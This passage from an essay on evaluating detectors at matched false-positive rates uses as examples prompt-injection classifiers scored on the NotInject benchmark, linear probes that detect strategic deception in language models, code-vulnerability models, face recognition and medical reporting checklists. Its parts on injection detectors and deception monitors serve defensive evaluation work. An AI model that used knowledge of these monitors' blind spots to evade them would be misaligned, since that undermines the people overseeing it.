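| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
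| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Neither PromptGuard nor ProtectAIv2 could reliably tell attacks from the NotInject prompts, which are harmless but use the same vocabulary. PromptGuard had the highest detection rate, but it flagged a slightly larger share of the NotInject prompts than of the attacks. ProtectAIv2 flagged few other harmless prompts, but it flagged NotInject prompts almost as often as attacks.

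The detectors ran at their own settings, so most of the rows don't allow a fair ranking, but a few detectors happened to have false-positive rates similar enough to compare. LakeraGuard and GPT-4o flagged nearly the same share of harmless prompts, both in NotInject and outside it, and GPT-4o found 26 percentage points more of the attacks. ProtectAIv2 and InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector, flagged similar shares of the harmless prompts outside NotInject. InjecGuard found far more attacks and flagged far fewer NotInject prompts, so it was clearly better in this test.

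A result on hard negatives has to be reported with the detection rate at the same threshold. Every NotInject prompt is harmless, so a detector that never raises an alarm would get a perfect score on the set. LlamaGuard3 flagged only one NotInject prompt, but it also missed more than 70% of attacks. Li and Liu describe accuracy near 50% on this set as close to random guessing. A coin toss would score about that, but even 100% accuracy would not prove that a detector can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

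Experiments with InjecGuard's training data show why the hard set, NotInject, was worth building. One version added examples in formats such as emails, spreadsheets and web pages, which attackers exploit but which were scarce in the original data. It found 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, and flagged 18.6% of harmless prompts outside NotInject, down from 21.5%. But it also flagged 35.7% of NotInject prompts, up from 24.8%, a problem the other two measures did not show.

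They then fed the classifier every word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless training sentences around those fragments. After retraining from scratch, InjecGuard flagged 12.7% of NotInject prompts and found slightly more attacks than before. The detector never trained on NotInject, but the same language model wrote the NotInject prompts and the new training sentences from the same instructions. Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with that style of sentence, and harmless prompts written by real users would be a better check.

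### Monitors of language models

Other monitors use a language model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise when a model was being deceptive. Their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when the threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception.

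The threshold is set to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary negatives, so that rate doesn't cover hard negatives such as honest answers about fraud or a story with a lying character. For example, if such cases made up 2% of the traffic and the probe flagged 30% of them, the overall false-positive rate would be about 1.6%, and more than a third of all false alarms would come from that 2%. The probe's reported AUCs for separating honest from deceptive responses in the test datasets are encouraging, at 0.96 to 0.999, but an AUC doesn't give the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold.

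Tests on harmless look-alike prompts are easier to find for classifiers that read text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents the safety classifier LLaDA-Guard, gives results on NotInject for several newer models.

| Classifier | Flagged with one attack word | Flagged with three attack words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 of 113 | 0 of 113 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 of 113 | 0 of 113 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 113 | 3 of 113 |
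| Qwen3Guard | 0 of 113 | 4 of 113 |
| Granite | 2 of 113 | 12 of 113 |

Granite's increase from 2 to 12 is unlikely to be chance, since a classifier equally sensitive in both cases would produce a split this uneven only about once in a hundred tests. The increases for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are too small to rule out chance. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 prompts, so its flagging rate on this kind of prompt is probably below 0.9%, though not necessarily zero.

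These rates are far lower than those of the worst detectors in 2024, but detection of prompt injections may not have improved by as much. Classifiers built to find harmful content in general may not be very sensitive to injection vocabulary, which may also be why LlamaGuard3 already had a very low rate in 2024. The new classifiers would show progress only if they also detected most injections at the same thresholds.

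NotInject may also be getting too easy. Four of the five classifiers flagged at most 1 of the 113 prompts with two attack words, and two of those four flagged nothing in the whole set, so the test can hardly distinguish the best classifiers. It has been public since 2024, so developers could have trained on it, on purpose or by accident. Li and Liu warned that it might underestimate false alarms in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. A newer test would need fresh prompts, preferably from real users in the field where the classifier will run.

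### A program before and after its repair

Software offers unusually good hard negatives, because a security fix often leaves most of the code unchanged. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones. It includes 5,480 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text.

Five language models for code were trained on the older part of the dataset and tested on the newest part. With each threshold set for a false-positive rate of at most 0.5% on the full test set, the models found 8% to 11% of vulnerable functions. This is poor, but still around 20 times what random alarms would find.

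The results are different on the pairs. Ding and colleagues tested these at the models' ordinary settings, not at the 0.5% limit, and reported how often a model got both versions right, flagged both, flagged neither or got them the wrong way round. The next table shows the share of each group flagged at the same settings, calculated from those figures and from accuracy and F1 on the full test set.

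| Model | Vulnerable functions, full test | Harmless functions, full test | Vulnerable functions, pairs | Repaired functions, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 15.2% | 1.1% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| CodeBERT | 15.4% | 0.9% | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| UniXcoder | 16.0% | 0.9% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| StarCoder2 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 15.2% | 1.1% | 13.8% | 12.8% |

On the full test set, every model flagged vulnerable functions more than ten times as often as harmless ones. When vulnerable functions were paired with their repaired versions, every model flagged the repaired version almost as often as the vulnerable one. CodeGen2.5 flagged only the vulnerable function in 17 of 564 pairs and only the repaired one in 11, a split that fair coin tosses would often produce.

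Both results can be true because repaired functions make up only about 2% of the harmless functions in the full test. By the mixture formula, CodeGen2.5's false-positive rate of 12.8% on them adds less than 0.3 points to its overall rate, but they still account for about a quarter of its false alarms. A programmer who fixes a flaw and runs the detector again would often see the same warning.

The models may have learned which functions are likely to be vulnerable without learning to recognise the flaw. According to *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026), vulnerabilities are 34 times as common among the longest functions in PrimeVul's training data as among the shortest. A detector could do fairly well on ordinary code by flagging long functions, but length would barely help it distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version, because the two are nearly the same length.

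These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Researchers still use the pairs, however. *VulInstruct* (2025) calls them particularly challenging even for leading language models, and *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) tests several detection systems on them.

F1 can be misleading when a test contains only pairs. Half the functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67, as *AEGIS* (2026) points out, despite a false-positive rate of 100%. *AEGIS* also uses a better measure, the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones. This equals the detection rate minus the false-positive rate on the pairs, so flagging everything scores zero. CodeGen2.5 scores about one percentage point.

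### Impostors of the same age, sex and origin

A face-recognition system compares two photographs and scores how likely they are to show the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people. Random pairs of strangers are mostly easy negatives because they often differ in sex, age or origin.

NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019) measured how false matches changed as the impostors became more similar. It used 883,356 portraits of 696,288 people, taken in immigration offices against a white background, and compared about 195 billion pairs. The easiest level used impostors selected at random, which NIST calls "zero effort". Seven further levels matched the two people on one, two or all three of sex, age group and country.

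Each algorithm's threshold stayed fixed at the value that had given three false matches per 100,000 comparisons in a separate experiment with police mugshots. Any change in the false-match rate between levels therefore comes from the choice of impostors.

A test with random impostors would barely detect a high false-match rate among impostors matched on sex, age and country. NIST's two sexes, five age groups and 24 countries make 240 groups. If people were spread evenly across them, only one random pair in 240 would match on all three. Even if matched pairs had a false-match rate 100 times that of other pairs, the overall rate would be only 1.4 times the rate for unmatched pairs.

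Which impostors to use depends on the threat. Someone trying to travel on another person's passport would look for one belonging to a person of similar age, sex and appearance, so testing with random impostors would make a border check seem safer than it is. When the concern is an accidental match in a search of a large database, the impostors should reflect the mix of people in that database.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a continuing series of results last updated in March 2025, now measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false-match rate of 0.003% and reports the lowest and highest rates among the demographic groups. Readers can therefore compare algorithms at the same overall rate and see which groups the errors affect most.

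The differences can be large. According to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, false-match rates in one NIST example were 0.1% for black women and 0.025% for black men, and the stated ratios imply about 0.01% for white men. The association stresses that all these rates are low, but a black woman was still ten times as likely as a white man to be matched with someone else. NIST notes that such differences occur even with good photographs, when an algorithm's scores are shifted for one group, possibly because its training images included too few people from that group.

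### Choosing hard negatives fairly

The easiest way to find hard negatives is to run a detector and collect its false alarms. This is useful for improving that detector but unfair in a comparison. Suppose two detectors each flag 10,000 of a million harmless prompts, with 4,000 prompts flagged by both. On a hard set made from the first detector's false alarms, the first has a false-positive rate of 100% and the second 40%. A set made from the second detector's false alarms reverses these rates, although both detectors have the same rate on the full million prompts.

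Developers can introduce this bias without meaning to. They notice that the leading detector fails on some kind of case, collect more examples of it, and build a detector that handles them well. The new detector may be a real improvement on those cases, but nobody has looked as hard for the cases it gets wrong.

Collecting false alarms from both detectors removes the advantage one would have over the other. In the example, the combined set has 16,000 prompts, and each detector flags 62.5% of them. But a third detector whose false alarms weren't included would still have an unfair advantage over both.

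A better method is to choose hard negatives by a rule that doesn't use any detector's score. PrimeVul pairs two versions of a function that share at least 80% of their text, and NIST pairs two people from the same demographic groups. When no simple rule works, experts can choose the cases without seeing the scores. For example, an engineer could list conditions that might resemble a fault, such as start-ups, load changes and recent maintenance, and the factory could collect recordings of each. Listing several kinds matters because a case that confuses one detector design may be easy for another.

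NotInject mostly follows this approach, since its words came from frequency counts and human judgement. But GPT-4o-mini also checked the sentences for anything that looked like an injection. If this check removed the sentences it flagged, it may have favoured GPT-4o, a related model in the comparison. A model that helps select the cases should not be closely related to any of the detectors.

Operators can't predict how many false alarms they will get from a detector's false-positive rate on a hard set, even a fairly chosen one. If a detector flags 43% of NotInject prompts, and 0.5% of real prompts resembled those, they would add about 0.2 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate.

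Mixing hard and ordinary negatives in convenient numbers doesn't solve this either. If an evaluator tested A and B on equal numbers of both and set each threshold to flag 1% of the pool, A would find 29% of anomalies and B 58%. That 29-point lead compares with about 13 points when 10% of negatives are hard. The evaluator can still collect extra hard cases to measure their false-positive rate precisely, but must then weight each one less, so that their total weight is h.

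To estimate h, the operator can draw a random sample of real negatives and have people label each one hard or easy without seeing any scores. If 100 of 1,000 are hard, the 95% interval for the share is about 8% to 12%. The whole interval is well above 4.4%, the share at which the ranking of A and B reverses, so B is the better choice at an overall false-positive rate of 1%. If only 44 are hard, the interval is about 3% to 6%, which includes 4.4%, so the operator would need a larger sample to know which detector to buy.

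## What must a report say for readers to check the comparison?

Readers can check a comparison of detectors only if they know the counts behind each rate and how and when the evaluator chose each threshold. Many papers leave some of this out. Medicine has had a checklist for such details since 2003, and network monitoring now has a draft of one.

### Checklists from medicine

STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is a checklist for papers about medical tests. The 2015 version has 30 items, and *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains the reason for each.

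Under item 12a, authors define each cut-off, explain why they chose it, and state whether it was "prespecified" or "exploratory". *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* lists this distinction among the main changes in 2015. A prespecified cut-off can come from earlier studies, clinical practice, a guideline or the manufacturer. Authors who have none of these sources may be tempted to pick a cut-off from their own results, which causes the bias already seen in the depression questionnaire.

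Cohen and colleagues illustrate this item with a comparison at a fixed false-positive rate. Researchers compared a risk model with a stool test for bowel cancer screening. They set the stool test's cut-off at 50 ng/ml, which the Dutch screening programme expected to use, and measured the model's detection rate at the specificity the stool test had at that cut-off. They therefore based the false-positive rate on a real programme's cut-off, not on the results.

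Several other items also carry over to detectors.

| STARD 2015 item | What authors report | Equivalent for detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 16 | Unclear and missing results | Cases a detector couldn't score |
| 18 | Intended sample size and how they determined it | Planned numbers of negatives and anomalies |
| 21b | Other diagnoses among people without the disease | Kinds of hard negative |
| 23 | Test results tabulated against the true diagnosis | Alarms among negatives and among anomalies |
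| 28 and 29 | Registration number and full protocol | The contract and its date |

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist to AI with 18 new or modified items, developed through a process involving more than 240 people. Under the guideline, authors also describe how they trained and validated the system, whether the test data contain the disease in realistic proportions, and how any external dataset differs from the training data. They state whether others can get the data and code, and whether anyone has stored the system's outputs for later audit. The rule on cut-offs is the same as in 2015.

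A completed checklist can also show readers what is missing. One copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, completed for a study that used sound recordings, shows where the cut-offs are reported. The entries for intended sample size, error analysis, registration, protocol, and data and code are blank. Some of that information may exist elsewhere, but a reader would have to ask for it.

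STARD covers only reporting, so a paper can follow every item and still describe a badly designed study. Reviewers who combine many studies use a separate tool, QUADAS-2, to judge the risk of bias. One of its questions is whether the researchers specified the threshold in advance. A "no" suggests possible bias, and the reviewers then decide how serious it is. If the paper doesn't give enough information, they can rate the risk as unclear. QUADAS-C, an extension for studies that compare tests, adds a question about whether the way the researchers ran the tests gave one of them an advantage.

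### A draft for network monitoring

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has adopted drafts on detecting network anomalies. *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026) points out that none of them defines how to measure accuracy. According to Anjum, one of these drafts, *Network Anomaly Detection Framework* (Graf and colleagues, 2026), reports 20 monitored disruptions and 52 false positives since December 2022. Readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from those counts without also knowing how many uneventful periods the detector watched.

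Anjum's document is an Internet-Draft. The current version dates from September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. He submitted it as an individual, so it carries no IETF endorsement. Internet-Drafts can change or disappear at any time, and under the IETF's standard notice, people should cite them only as "work in progress".

The draft covers detectors of any kind, from fixed limits to neural networks. Its main measure is AUC, which evaluators report alongside the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. Anjum describes how most of the other measures mislead and what to report with them.

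| Measure or choice | How it can mislead | What Anjum requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Flagging everything scores 0.57 if 40% of windows are anomalous | Give the share of anomalies and the F1 from flagging everything |
| Threshold | Tuning it on labelled anomalies gives results no operator could get | Explain how it was chosen |
| Share of fault episodes found | Flagging everything finds them all | Give precision per window too |
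| Point adjustment | Random scores can beat a useful detector | Don't use it |
| Average delay | It can hide faults that users noticed first | Give the whole distribution |
| Window length | A ranking may hold at only one length | Repeat the main comparison at a neighbouring length |

Most of these warnings come from Anjum's study of eight detectors on two test systems, in which he deliberately caused 40 kinds of fault. Three detectors had an F1 of 0.582, the same score as flagging everything. Their AUCs were between 0.17 and 0.22, so they ranked most faults as more normal than normal operation. The best detector had an AUC of 0.960 on his data but only 0.33 to 0.52 on another team's. He ran the study before writing the draft and concedes that it doesn't meet all of the draft's requirements.

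The August version, *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection*, lists what every evaluation report must contain:

- which cases the evaluator scored, what share of them were anomalous, and how recovery periods counted
- the window length
- how the evaluator chose the threshold, and whether labelled anomalies were available for it
- both area measures, and precision, detection rate and F1 at the chosen threshold, with their spread over repeated runs
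- the F1 from flagging everything
- the share of fault episodes found
- the exact version of the dataset

The September version adds the share of events a detector finds when it monitors several data streams, and a statement of how the evaluator labelled those streams.

Neither version requires the detectors to have the same false-positive rate, and AUC is a poor guide at low rates, as P and Q showed. But the required figures let a reader work out each detector's false-positive rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, with P for precision, gives

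F = πD(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P).

If 30% of windows are anomalous, a detector with 80% detection and 90% precision has a false-positive rate of 3.8%. One with 76% detection and 95% precision has a rate of 1.7%, so the two weren't compared at the same false-positive rate. But at low rates, rounding makes this calculation unreliable. With 80% detection, a precision printed as "99%" could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.17% to 0.52%. Reporting the counts of false positives and normal windows avoids this rounding error.

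### A model results table

Suppose an evaluator tests two forged-invoice detectors, J and K, on 5,000 genuine invoices and 200 forged ones, each from a different supplier. Of the genuine invoices, 400 are hard negatives because somebody corrected them by hand. The contract sets a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. After the test, the evaluator also resets both thresholds so that each detector flags exactly 50 genuine invoices.

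| Detector | Nominal rate | False alarms / negatives | Realised rate (95% interval) | Anomalies found / total (95% interval) | Hard negatives flagged | Setting fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1% | 48 / 5,000 | 0.96% (0.7% to 1.3%) | 124 / 200, 62% (55% to 69%) | 8 / 400, 2.0% | Yes |
| K | 1% | 31 / 5,000 | 0.62% (0.4% to 0.9%) | 118 / 200, 59% (52% to 66%) | 22 / 400, 5.5% | Yes |
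| J, reset | 1% | 50 / 5,000 | 1.00% (none) | 125 / 200, 62.5% (55% to 69%) | 9 / 400, 2.3% | No |
| K, reset | 1% | 50 / 5,000 | 1.00% (none) | 132 / 200, 66% (59% to 72%) | 36 / 400, 9.0% | No |

J found six more forgeries than K at the thresholds fixed beforehand. But K's threshold was probably too strict, since the whole interval for its realised false-positive rate is below 1%. After the reset, K found seven more than J. The reset rows have no interval for the realised rate because the evaluator chose those thresholds on the same 5,000 invoices. The detection intervals in those rows are somewhat too narrow because they treat the thresholds as fixed.

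With the counts, readers can calculate the intervals by whatever method they prefer, which they couldn't do from percentages alone. The counts also show how strong the evidence is, since finding no false positives in 3,000 cases is much stronger evidence of a low rate than finding none in 30. Readers can also check whether a reported percentage is possible. The rate of 8.00% in Mullett's study, for example, couldn't have come from 38 controls.

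Readers can also split the results by group. Without the hard negatives, J has 40 false alarms on 4,600 ordinary invoices (0.87%) and K has 9 (0.20%), so 22 of K's 31 false alarms came from the corrected invoices. At the original thresholds, a company that corrects 20% of its invoices by hand instead of 8% could expect false-positive rates of about 1.1% for J and 1.3% for K, so K would no longer have the lower rate.

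A report needs to count cases without a usable score separately. Cohen and colleagues cite medical tests in which up to 40% of results were neither positive nor negative. Suppose K couldn't read 50 of the genuine invoices, and the evaluator counted them as raising no alarm. If a clerk had to check each of them anyway, K would have caused 81 unnecessary checks in total, or 1.6% of genuine invoices.

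Readers also need to know how often the detectors disagreed, because even the counts in the model table don't show whether J's lead of six forgeries is more than luck.

| | K found it | K missed it |
|---|---|---|
| J found it | 104 | 20 |
| J missed it | 14 | 62 |

A split of 20 to 14 is well within chance, and the paired 95% interval for J's lead is about −2.7 to 8.7 percentage points. But the totals would also be 124 and 118 if six forgeries were found only by J and none only by K. If the detectors were equally good, a split that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. These four numbers take up little space, and readers can't work them out from the rest of the table.

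### A comparison that two researchers declined to make

Sometimes a report should state that the results can't support a comparison. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) studies detectors of folds, marker ink, air bubbles and blurred areas in microscope images of tissue. The detectors learn from clean tissue and flag whatever looks different. The researchers suspected that the software selecting the clean tissue was leaving out normal fat and lung, because both contain large clear spaces.

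They tested this on 16 slides, training on 12 and testing on the other four in turn. With the usual selection software, a detector based on a diffusion model wrongly flagged 10.2% of the tissue on clean slides. With software that kept the fat and lung, it flagged 1.6%. A second detector, which compares each patch with its nearest match in the clean tissue, improved much less, from 10.6% to 9.0%.

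Moutselos and Maglogiannis used the same rule to set each detector's threshold from its own scores. A shared rule doesn't guarantee a shared false-positive rate, and on one frozen slide the nearest-match detector flagged 98% of the tissue while the diffusion model flagged about 7%. They explained that they didn't compare the detectors' sensitivities because the shares of flagged tissue differed so widely. They could have reset both thresholds to flag the same share of clean tissue, but leaving the comparison out was much better than printing a misleading one.

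### Publishing near misses

Moutselos and Maglogiannis also set a criterion before each of their 13 analyses and published a table showing which ones were met. Four were not, two of them narrowly. Those two analyses used images from other hospitals, and their criterion required false positives to fall by at least 20% and the whole 97.5% interval to show a reduction.

| Tissue region scored | New false positives divided by old | Interval | Why it failed |
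|---|---|---|---|
| Found by software | 0.780 | 0.505 to 1.002 | The interval just reaches above 1 |
| Marked by a person | 0.806 | 0.671 to 0.988 | The reduction is just under 20% |

Either result would have counted as a success under a slightly looser criterion. The researchers called both inconclusive but printed the numbers, so readers can disagree with the criterion.

Mullett did the same with a more awkward result when he published benchmarks that every detector failed, including his own. Readers learn less about detectors when such results go unpublished. If six teams each tested a detector with a true false-positive rate of 10% on 38 independent controls, on average about one would fall within his band by chance. If only passing results were published, readers would see one apparently well-calibrated detector and not know about the five failures.

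A report of a benchmark with no winner should still give each detector's closest setting, with its counts and the limit it missed.

### Reporting an amended contract

If the evaluator changes the contract, readers need to know what changed, when and why, who had already seen which results, and the verdict under both versions. For the invoice test, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Record |
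|---|---|
| Date | 14 May, three days after the test |
| Change | Both thresholds reset to flag 50 of the 5,000 genuine invoices |
| Reason | K's realised rate was well below 1% |
| Who had seen results | The evaluator, all of them; K's developers, only K's; J's developers, none |
| Verdict under the original contract | J ahead, 124 to 118 |
| Verdict under the amended contract | K ahead, 132 to 125 |

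The entry on who had seen results often matters most. Someone who had seen no results can't have chosen a change to suit a detector. Someone who had seen only the false alarms could still do so, though with less freedom than someone who had seen everything. For example, anyone who knew that K had raised only 31 false alarms could guess that a reset would help K.

Changes to the test data need the same treatment. Anjum considers an operator who keeps adding newly confirmed faults to a test set. If the old version of a detector scored 70% on last year's faults and the new version scores 75% on this year's, the newer faults may be easier to detect. The operator has to run both versions on the current set before calling the difference an improvement.

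### What preregistration and frozen files can prove

To preregister a test, the evaluator deposits the contract with a public registry that records the date. An easier alternative is to publish a cryptographic hash of the contract, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so if a hash published on 1 May matches the contract, the evaluator must have written the contract by 1 May.

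Readers can check whether the evaluator kept to the plan only if the report states it. According to Cohen and colleagues, 88% of 126 diagnostic accuracy reports published in leading journals in 2010 gave no clear hypothesis.

Freezing data and code also lets other people repeat the calculation. Before changing the training data, Moutselos and Maglogiannis checked that their rebuilt training procedure exactly reproduced the original detector's training record, so the differences they found later came from the data and not from an accidental change in the code. They also disclosed that they had already run the original detector once on the images from other hospitals.

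A dated plan can't show what happened before its date. A developer could try 50 settings on a public test set, register the best one, and then report its result on the same set. The hash would match and the code would reproduce every number, but the reported detection rate would still be too high. A developer could also register ten plans and mention only the one that worked, or publish the hashes of ten files and reveal only one.

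No document can rule out unrecorded trials, so the protection has to come from how the test data is collected or held. The evaluator can collect the test cases after the registration date, or an outside organisation can hold the labels and log every submission. If neither is possible, the report can at least list every earlier run on the test data that the team knows of. Readers have to take that list on trust, but a team that wanted to hide a run would have to lie about it instead of just not mentioning it.

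### Two objections to fixing one rate

A comparison at a single false-positive rate doesn't show how the detectors perform at other rates. J could be ahead at 0.2% and K at 1%, and a company that can check only ten of every 5,000 genuine invoices would want J. The report should therefore also show the low-rate part of both ROC curves, up to the highest rate any likely user would accept. With 5,000 negatives, the curves are unreliable below about 0.2%, where they depend on fewer than ten invoices. The report should still judge the detectors at the rate in the contract.

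Ideally, the evaluator publishes each detector's score for every case, along with the case's correct label. Readers can then compare the detectors at any false-positive rate and count the cases where the detectors disagree. This is often possible even when the invoices are confidential, because a list of scores and labels needn't contain names or amounts.

The contract lets the company change the rate, which answers the other objection, that fixing a rate in advance can lock in a mistake. Suppose the company chose 1% and then discovered that its clerks had time for only ten false alarms in 5,000 invoices, or 0.2%. It would be silly to choose a detector by the 1% result. If nobody has seen any results, the company can change the rate to 0.2% and record the date and reason, without biasing the comparison. If the results are already out, it can report them at both rates and label the 0.2% result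 as post hoc. Before spending much money based on that result, it should run both detectors on more than 5,000 new invoices.
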